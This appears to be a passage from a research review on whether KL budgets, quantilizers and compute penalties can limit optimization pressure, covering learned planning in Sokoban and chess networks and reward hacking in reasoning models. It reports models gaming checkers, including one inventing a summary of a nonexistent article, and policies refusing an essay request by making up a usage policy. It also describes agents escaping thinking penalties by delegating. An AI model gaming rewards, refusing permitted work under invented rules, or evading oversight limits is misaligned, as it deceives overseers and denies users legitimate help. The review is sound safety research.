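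The experiment shows that an agent can switch to a simple behaviour, in this case silence, and stay with it using little of its budget. It doesn't show an agent switching on an internal search, because silence needs no planning. The dangerous policy in the theorem has a short description because "maximize U" is short, whereas the teacher's silence is simple because it is a fixed habit, which also happened to earn a high reward.

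### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL divergence per token. This did not make the teacher's behaviour more normal: the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Once the agent had used enough of its budget to switch, the longer episode gave it more time in the new pattern.

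The average per token also did not predict behaviour across the two lengths. An agent with 10 nats over 256 tokens and one with 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the second agent's total budget is large enough for a switch that would exceed the first's.

Developers often penalize KL divergence token by token. An average of 0.039 nats per token looks equally strict at any length, but over 100,000 tokens it adds up to about 3,900 nats. That is well above the 555 nats needed for 100 characters of code, and a 20-nat switch would use only half a percent of it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL divergence. For an agent that works for days, the relevant total covers its whole period of operation.

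### Do real base models contain a cheap switch?

Research on how language models learn to reason provides indirect evidence. Reinforcement learning on maths problems often makes a model's answers longer and more accurate, and researchers have measured how much of the base model's behaviour has to change.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models. The two models in each pair ranked different next tokens first at only 1 to 4 percent of positions, and the trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five. Inserting the trained model's top tokens at those positions gave the base model exactly the trained model's accuracy. This match was almost inevitable, because both models always output their top-ranked token, so the insertions re-created the trained model's answers. In the more informative control,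 random alternatives at the same positions did no better than the base model, so the gain depended on the particular tokens.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test by letting the base model sample its own tokens wherever the two models' top choices agreed. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

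| Method | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Forcing the base model to begin its answers with a single word recovered about a third of the gain from training. The trained model began its answers with the same word, which may prompt the base model to continue in a similar style. The improvement is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the base model, whose accuracy ranged from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut accuracy to 4.5 percent.

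The remaining gain required changes throughout the answer. About 4 percent of tokens came from the trained model, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,217. None of these was the base model's top choice, so each had a base probability of at most one half and used at least 0.69 nats, for a total of at least 170 nats per answer. Changing a small share of tokens can therefore still use many nats, and this method used them gradually to improve reasoning rather than all at once at the start.

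*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments that steered base models by adding vectors for particular kinds of reasoning to their internal activity. When the trained model had been trained with reinforcement learning alone, steering the base model on 5 to 12 percent of tokens closed most of the gap between the two. The paper concludes that this training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

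The change can also take little information to describe. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and trained only 13 new parameters, which take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76 to 91 percent, and to 95 percent with 120 new parameters.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, or 144 nats. If the original network behaved like a Solomonoff imitator, and its prior treated these 26 bytes like any other program of the same length, the bytes would add at most 144 nats to the KL divergence needed to switch on the search. But a trained network doesn't assign a probability to every possible change based on the length of its description. Adjusting one number can alter the probability of every token, so a small update can cause a large KL divergence. Morris and colleagues also started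 from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and they note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

These results make it plausible that a small budget can switch on better reasoning. They don't show that a base model contains a general planner that would pursue any proxy reward an agent might have.

### Can the network run the search?

The search in the theorem has unlimited computing time. A program that checks every plan can be very short, but with ten options at each of 20 steps, it must check 10²⁰ plans. Solomonoff induction gives a program the same weight no matter how slowly it runs, but a real network can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Experiments have found learned planning in some networks, but on a far smaller scale.

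Zhang and colleagues gave the base model 256 attempts at each AIME problem, and it solved 61.6 percent of the problems at least once. If a perfect grader chose the best of those attempts, the resulting policy would also solve 61.6 percent. By the best-of-n formula, this policy is at most 4.55 nats from the base model on each problem, so a budget of that size would allow it. The trained model, answering once, solved 19.8 percent in the same comparison.

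So a very small KL budget allows a policy that solves three times as many problems, but training did not find it. (Some of the 256 attempts may have been lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000.) To follow that policy without a grader, a network would have to recognize the correct answer itself. The trained model was limited by its ability rather than by the KL budget, so a budget that looks safe for a weak network may allow much more dangerous behaviour in a stronger one.

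Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm and that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They treat Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should concern us as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

An agent with access to other programs may not need to search internally, because it could write a short command that hands the task to a separate planner. The share of the budget this uses would depend on how likely the base policy is to write that command.

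### Making delegation improbable

Taylor's answer to this danger, as MIRI presents it, is a quantilizer whose base policy almost never delegates. The theorem weakens this answer if the base distribution comes from a learned imitator. Suppose people would never delegate, but the imitator gives delegation a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would delegate in at most one in 10 billion decisions on average, but a KL budget of 28 nats would allow it to delegate every time. Taylor's answer therefore works for a mild quantilizer, as long as the pressure stays well below the level needed to make delegation likely. It protects less well when an agent makes many decisions, each with its own quantilizer, because one successful delegation may be enough.

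Designers could use a language model as the base policy by prompting it to write as a good person who wants to complete a task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that choosing the best of many samples also favours those that imitate more capable authors. The selected plan might come from the model's imitation of an exceptional biologist or, in the worst case, of a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter there expects unsafe training data to be the bigger problem.

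Prompting also applies selection. If a prompt appears once in a billion documents, its continuation can be up to a billion times as likely after the prompt as it is across all documents, a cap of 20.7 nats before the quantilizer applies any selection of its own. A budget measured from the prompted model doesn't count this selection, so people need a reason to trust the model's behaviour under that prompt.

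### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Whenever the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

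Suppose the set contains three models, which assign probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11 to an action. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest, 0.11. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use a weighted average, so one model that predicts strange behaviour after an unprecedented event could add to the probability of that behaviour. In the pessimistic imitator, that model can only lower the probabilities of actions the other models expect.

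If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, so any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. This guarantees that a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people, and that it never does something they have no chance of doing.

But this only restores the protection a KL budget would give if the imitation of people were perfect, so rare disasters and heavy-tailed errors in the proxy remain a problem.

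The size of the set depends on a number, α. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, an α below 10⁻⁸ keeps it in the set throughout with at least 99 percent probability. Designers don't know that starting weight, so they would have to estimate it. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement and requests for help.

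Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer over time. The expected sum of the cubed request probabilities over all steps is finite. But with two possible actions and the numbers above, their bound on this sum is about 5 × 10³¹, which is far too large to be useful.

The imitator did much better in a toy example. It learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million possible models of a human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client left because of bad recommendations.

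Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model. The exact method must track the weights of a huge number of models, and its guarantee requires one of them to match the people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic. An agent limited in this way would also have to be free to decline to act, preferably with a person available to take over. It might also miss useful strategies that no person would try.

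Developers could train several networks and treat them as the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues think this could be a first step, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. If all the networks made the same mistake about what people would do, their predictions would agree and the imitator would not ask for help.

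## Do trained networks search internally, and can that search be capped?

If a network compares plans internally before it acts, limiting its outputs leaves part of the optimization pressure behind them unrestricted. Whether training produces such networks was mostly a theoretical question until researchers began to find plans inside small game-playing agents.

### Arguments for and against learned search

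Training can give a network habits suited to each kind of situation, or it can give it a search procedure that works out what to do when a situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes the better investment as situations become more varied. In their toy model, training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among habits for the N situations. Each situation then gets

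(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P is 10,000 and that f(x) is x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits from search, at the best x | Bits from habits | Total | Total with habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Nobody knows the real cost function, so the model shows only the direction of the effect. Hubinger and colleagues add that search can be compact. A general method for solving mazes may take less space to describe than every turn in one long maze, so a training process that favors simple networks may find the method even if it uses only one maze. Memory should also help a network search, because it lets the network carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

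They also give reasons to expect trained networks to rely on habits rather than search. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours doing the work in advance. Training also changes a network gradually, and a partial search procedure may be useless, so training may never reach a complete one.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes the same contrast in other terms. A *direct* optimizer compares options when a problem arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An *amortized* optimizer learns from many examples to go straight from a problem to an answer, and most modern machine learning works this way. Given enough computing time, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well it generalizes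 from training, so its behaviour is likely to stay closer to what it did in training.

The essay argues that powerful search is probably hard to fit inside current networks, since many of them pass each input through a fixed number of layers, with no loops or branches. But it also says that a network may learn some answers best by learning a small direct optimizer, and that a search could spread over several passes if earlier passes leave information for later ones.

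A network that searches internally does not necessarily search for flaws in its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a hypothetical AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. The AI may later learn what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. The essay limits this argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, and notes that starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument in ways it does not analyse. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward.

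Even if the essay is right, reward hacking remains possible. The coding models that learned to pass flawed tests could do so without any goal involving reward, because training happened to reinforce a trick that passed them. The argument mainly weakens the concern that a learned search will pursue the highest proxy reward through methods that never came up in training.

### Plans inside a box-pushing network

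The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a DRC, a small recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. Its developers trained it on reward alone, without giving it a planning procedure or an explicit model of the game.

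In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network's internal activity using *probes*, which are simple classifiers. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of the information. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

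Even if a plan can be read from the network's activity, the agent might not use it. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They then edited the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. With edits to the final layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random edits of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

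*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard hard levels. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the planned direction of a push, the agent's action changed to match in 49 percent of cases. The edits seemed to fail when the new direction would have jammed a box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious jam.

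The plan also improved when the network had more time to compute. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and the gain was largest on levels with long solutions. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not call this search, which they define as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network scores competing plans, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with how many positions a standard search algorithm would examine. They have low confidence in this conclusion. Bush and colleagues saw something closer to search. Their agent extended several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and replaced routes that turned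 out to be blocked.

### Walking in circles to think

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels. Several findings suggest that most of them give the network time to improve its plan, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with every step.

Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with a probe score of 51 percent against 68 percent. It then improved about 60 percent faster per step. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with pauses of the same length, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also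 trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

Training rewarded this behaviour. Finishing a level earns 10 points and a four-step loop loses 0.4, so the loop raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

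The network can use nine layers of computation per move, so a four-step loop gives it another 36 before the agent commits to a push. The nine-layer limit therefore doesn't cap total planning, because the agent can get more computation by making extra moves. The evaluations' 120-move time limit caps the total at 1,080 layers per level.

However, the agent did not defeat a safety limit. Nobody had chosen the nine layers as a safeguard, and pacing was a legitimate way to earn more of the reward its developers had set. A larger penalty per step would presumably have trained away much of the pacing.

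### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this planning to particular weights. The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. In many of these grids, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square in one particular direction. The network builds a plan from these grids in four steps.

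1. It marks possible pushes next to boxes and targets.
2. Small groups of weights extend these marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two routes need different pushes from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

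Erasing what the 59 plan-related grids had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

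The researchers conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimizes for an objective. They argue that the numbers in the grids record the plan and also act as rough estimates of value, because targets spread positive numbers along a route and obstacles spread negative ones. These estimates leave out the 0.1-point penalty per step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one links up first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer one. Its internal objective therefore differs from the training reward, though harmlessly in this case.

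Competing fragments of a route may count as a search over plans, depending on how strictly one reads the definition. The answer makes little difference to a limit on outputs, which does not count the routes the network discards before it moves.

The 40-by-40 experiment suggests a more direct cap, since weakening the same weights might shorten the agent's plans. Developers would need an equally detailed account of any network they wanted to limit this way. Taufeeque and colleagues believe theirs is the most detailed so far for a network of this complexity.

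### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, combines a network with an explicit tree search. Its developers train the move-choosing part of the network to match how often the search tries each move, which makes the network an amortized optimizer by design. But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) showed that the network also learned to look ahead on its own.

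Researchers studied a chess network without its tree search, on puzzles with a single best line of play. They replaced its internal activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position, and found that this had an unusually large effect on the network's choice when the square was part of a future move. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes can also read the opponent's moves from the network's activity, though replacing that activity did not conclusively show that the network uses them.

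Leela's network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, with 15 layers and no loops. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't prevent look-ahead, although it must limit how far ahead the network can look. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building an explicit search into a system might make training less likely to produce a hidden one, but Leela's network learned to look ahead even though the system already had an explicit tree search. Capping the number of positions that the tree search examines would leave this internal look-ahead in place.

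Look-ahead does not always decide the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports which move the network would have chosen after each layer. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68 percent. When the researchers steered the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles.

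In these puzzles, a learned habit restrained a learned search, but editing the network's activity removed the restraint. Tests of a network's outputs can therefore underestimate what it has computed internally. Getting the network to output such a solution may also use little of a KL budget. If a network gives the winning move a probability of 10 percent, making that move certain takes only 2.3 nats.

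The Sokoban and chess results come from networks that each play one game with fixed rules. Whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal is unresolved, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. A language model also has a fixed number of layers for each token, but it can get more computation by writing more tokens, much as the Sokoban agent does by pacing.

### Charging for computation

Developers might discourage internal search by penalizing computing time during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to favour ready-made heuristics, but expect a penalty on the length of a program's description to favour search. A time penalty can only have an effect where computing time varies, and a network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time on every input. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews proposals for favouring fast algorithms and notes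 that it is unclear how directly these proposals apply to neural networks.

Another approach is to make the finished agent count its own thinking as a loss. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* shows how this could lead a maximizer to settle for a good enough plan. In its example, an agent draws plans at random, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and loses c for each draw. If its best plan so far is worth m, another draw improves on it by (1 − m)²/2 on average. The agent should therefore stop once m exceeds 1 − √(2c).

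An agent that follows this rule carries out a random plan from the top √(2c) of the distribution. If the plans come from a trusted base policy, the agent is an exact quantilizer with q = √(2c), and it has the same ratio cap of 1/q.

| Cost per plan | Value at which the agent stops | Average number of plans drawn | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |

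The cap loosens as thinking takes fewer resources. If faster hardware cut the resources needed per plan by a factor of 100, the agent would apply ten times as much pressure without any change to its goal. The equivalence also fails if the agent has a better method than drawing plans at random. A planner that could go straight to the best plan would need very few steps and would have no ratio cap.

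Like Forethought's risk-averse agent, this agent already maximizes expected utility, so it may have no reason to rewrite itself. It might even switch itself off once the downsides of further thought outweigh the possible benefits.

### Moving the work elsewhere

The obvious way for an agent to avoid a penalty on thinking is to have something else do the thinking. A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* asks why the agent would not build a copy of itself without the constraint. Designers could extend the penalty to every helper and successor, but they would have to define which later computation the agent is responsible for. If the definition is too narrow, it leaves a loophole, and if it is too broad, it could penalize the agent for the thinking of every person it influences.

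The post accepts that any practical measure will have loopholes, but argues that even a poor one may partly protect itself, because an agent that stops at the first good enough plan is less likely to come across a plan that evades the charge. This protection weakens over time. If each decision has a 0.1 percent chance of leading to an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 decisions is 63 percent. A partial escape also reduces the charge for further thinking, which makes the next escape easier to find. An agent could therefore change abruptly from accepting a good enough plan to maximizing.

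Penalizing elapsed time would close part of the loophole, because time passes no matter which machine does the work. The agent could choose a finishing time T and maximize U(T) − λT, where U(T) is the value of the world at time T and λ is the penalty per unit of time. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, no plan that takes more than 100 hours is worthwhile. But the agent would still look for the best plan it could find within those hours, and it could run the search on thousands of computers at once. Nothing its helpers did after T would affect its score, either.

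## Do the limits hold for language models that reason before they answer?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It can use this text to propose an answer, find a mistake and try another. An outer best-of-n step counts all of this as one sample.

### Counting candidates inside one sample

The comparisons a reasoning model makes before each answer multiply the number of answers developers choose from, as with the idealized network that compares 1,000 plans before each output. If the model picks the best of 64 independent candidates exactly as the proxy would, and developers then keep the best of four such answers, the result is equivalent to best-of-256.

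This is an argument about accounting, not an experimental result, and the hidden selection can be much weaker than the example suggests.

| What the model does within each of four samples | Equivalent best-of-n | Average proxy rank of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes one candidate | 4 | 80.0% |
| Compares 64 independent candidates by the proxy | 256 | 99.6% |
| Compares 16 versions each of four ideas by the proxy, where all versions of an idea score the same | 16 | 94.1% |
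| Compares 64 independent candidates by a standard unrelated to the proxy | 4 | 80.0% |

A model's own standard will often agree only partly with the proxy. If the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 64 candidates by the model's standard raises average proxy reward about as much as choosing the best of 5 by the proxy. The extra selection may even help if the model's standard is closer to the true reward than the proxy is. If the candidates are much worse than the model's usual direct answers, the best of 64 may be no more extreme than one of those direct answers.

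A KL budget can also miss search that happens during reasoning. If the base policy already compares 64 candidates before every answer, a policy that copies it exactly has zero KL divergence from it, however strongly both search. A budget measured from an older model that rarely reasons this way would count the decision to search, but not the search itself.

Agents can also test candidates by running them. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives agents four hours to improve a training procedure for AI models. In its tests with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the median number of evaluations in a run from 4 to 16, and the output from 11,000 to 109,000 tokens. An outer count would be one sample at either setting. An agent can use each result to choose its next attempt, so the 16 evaluations are not independent draws, and the search could be either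 stronger or narrower than best-of-16.

### How developers train reasoning models

Developers usually train these models with *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the model's code on tests. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Its standard form includes a KL penalty.

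*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of thought. It also replaces the learned reward model, which a policy can often hack, with a simple rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for ordinary GRPO. The paper's breakdown of that gain covers five other changes, so it does not show how much removing the KL penalty contributed. *UloRL* (2025) and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also train without a KL penalty.

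DAPO keeps a different limit, called clipping. In each round, the model writes answers and the algorithm then updates it several times. Once a token in a successful answer has become 1.28 times as likely as it was when the model wrote it, the algorithm stops using that token to raise its own probability for the rest of the round. This resembles a ratio cap, but the reference point moves with the policy, so increases of 1.28 times per round would compound to just over a millionfold in 56 rounds.

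A ratio cap usually lets a token's probability rise by a factor of at most 1.2 in a round. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. DAPO deliberately raises the factor because 1.2 held back rare tokens, but holding back rare outputs is what makes a ratio cap useful for safety.

DAPO also penalizes answers longer than 16,384 tokens, and the penalty grows up to the maximum length of 20,480. This limits search within a sample, since 64 candidates would get only 320 tokens each, but the penalty is meant to stabilize training.

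A rule that checks answers is a better proxy than most learned reward models, but it may encourage search. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards based only on the final answer teach models to guess and verify. Guessing always has a better chance of reward than giving up, and the rule gives the same reward whether the model derived the answer or found it by trial and error. The paper suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step. If the conjecture is right, standard reasoning training directly rewards the kind of search that outer limits don't count.

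### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

How much a KL budget would restrict reasoning training depends on what the training does. Even a small budget allows a policy that reliably repeats the base model's occasional successes or its occasional hacks.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run,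 single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Some of the base models' late successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and it had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

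Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger teacher did extend what a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this by finding problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, giving the model a teacher's guidance with them, and then applying reinforcement learning. Scores rose across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. Because the teacher introduces the new patterns, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extends what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would.

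In one of their tests, a small KL penalty (weight 0.001) left single-attempt accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Staying close to the base policy in KL divergence does little to preserve the variety of its answers, because a policy can drop nine tenths of those answers and still be only 2.3 nats away. That doesn't explain why the model with the penalty lost more variety than the one without it.

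### Does a stronger KL penalty reduce hacking?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured hacking at KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, and treated the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true reward. The trained models hacked the judge in a similar way at every weight. They answered without a chain of thought, so the experiment doesn't test the accounting argument.

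Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and adding a note praising the refusal. One policy, asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, claimed that the platform did not allow essays, and gpt-oss-120b gave it the top score. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 90 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5. Developers who used scores from the stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to decide when to stop training or to set a KL budget would not have caught this hack.

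*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a different failure, in which models rewarded for being certain of their own answers tend to become excessively certain and give less varied responses. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 moderately slowed this collapse in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

For Ackermann and colleagues, lowering the KL weight gradually during training also failed to match periodic resets of the base policy.

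### Does more reasoning increase hacking?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. In one setting, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but one task file is empty, and the checking script looks only at the answers' format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

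Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions given further reasoning training. The training raised the hacking rate by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Some of the earlier versions were too weak to make progress in the harder settings, so they couldn't hack there. The researchers can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it produced.

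Changing the reasoning effort of a finished model avoids both problems. All six models in this test hacked more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. For some models, reasoning increased from 2,480 tokens to 16,000. Yet every model hacked less with more effort in at least one setting, and the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. We would not expect these exceptions if hacking simply rose with the number of candidates a model compared.

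Telling models not to use the particular exploit helped only partly. It lowered the hacking rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In real use, developers would seldom know the exploit well enough to forbid it.

A chain of thought can also change a network's internal activity before any hack appears. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used a classifier to look for hacking-related activity in models trained on data with a small share of misaligned examples. Asking for a chain of thought increased this activity in Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen models.

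Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to hack its reward. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, hacking generally rose as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven. It rose faster in models post-trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The sharpest increase came at five steps, when tasks also first included a step with hidden data or a recomputed grade, so length was not the only change. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' measured and real scores widened as the agents were allowed more steps.

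Claude Opus 4.5 did not hack in any of the four task families of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, but in SpecBench it hacked 84 percent of the time on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics chips. A model's hacking rate therefore depends on the tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex hacked less often on Kernel-Bench, at 70.5 percent, but its hacks produced larger gaps between measured and real performance. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

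### Hacking that survived several changes to training

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies reward hacking in small text-based puzzles. The model receives one reward, and the researchers track a second, hidden reward that reflects what the designers want. The model sees a grid and writes down its thoughts before each move, but nobody tells it the goal.

In the Boat Race puzzle, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns points by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can collect points indefinitely by stepping back and forth over one tile. On this puzzle, models that reasoned more tended to hack less. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged a hidden reward of 48.4. Its counterpart without extended reasoning averaged −9.1, and giving it more tokens did not help. GPT-5-mini repeated the loop even after noting in its reasoning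 that it was going back and forth. Its hidden reward was 12.7 at medium reasoning effort and 21.2 at high.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four did badly on both rewards. Afterward, the two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward in Boat Race and close to zero hidden reward, compared with about 50 for completing laps. In another puzzle, a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want the agent to use it. The 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 points of visible reward there and 25 of hidden reward. That model's runs on both puzzles ended before training had fully converged.

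The researchers tried several changes to training, mostly on the supervisor puzzle.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Give credit for individual steps as well as whole episodes | Same exploit |
| Prompt the model to explore | Exploit appears later |
| Show the last ten steps instead of two | Same exploit |
| Add a small reward for varied output | Same exploit |
| Make that reward ten times larger | Incoherent output |

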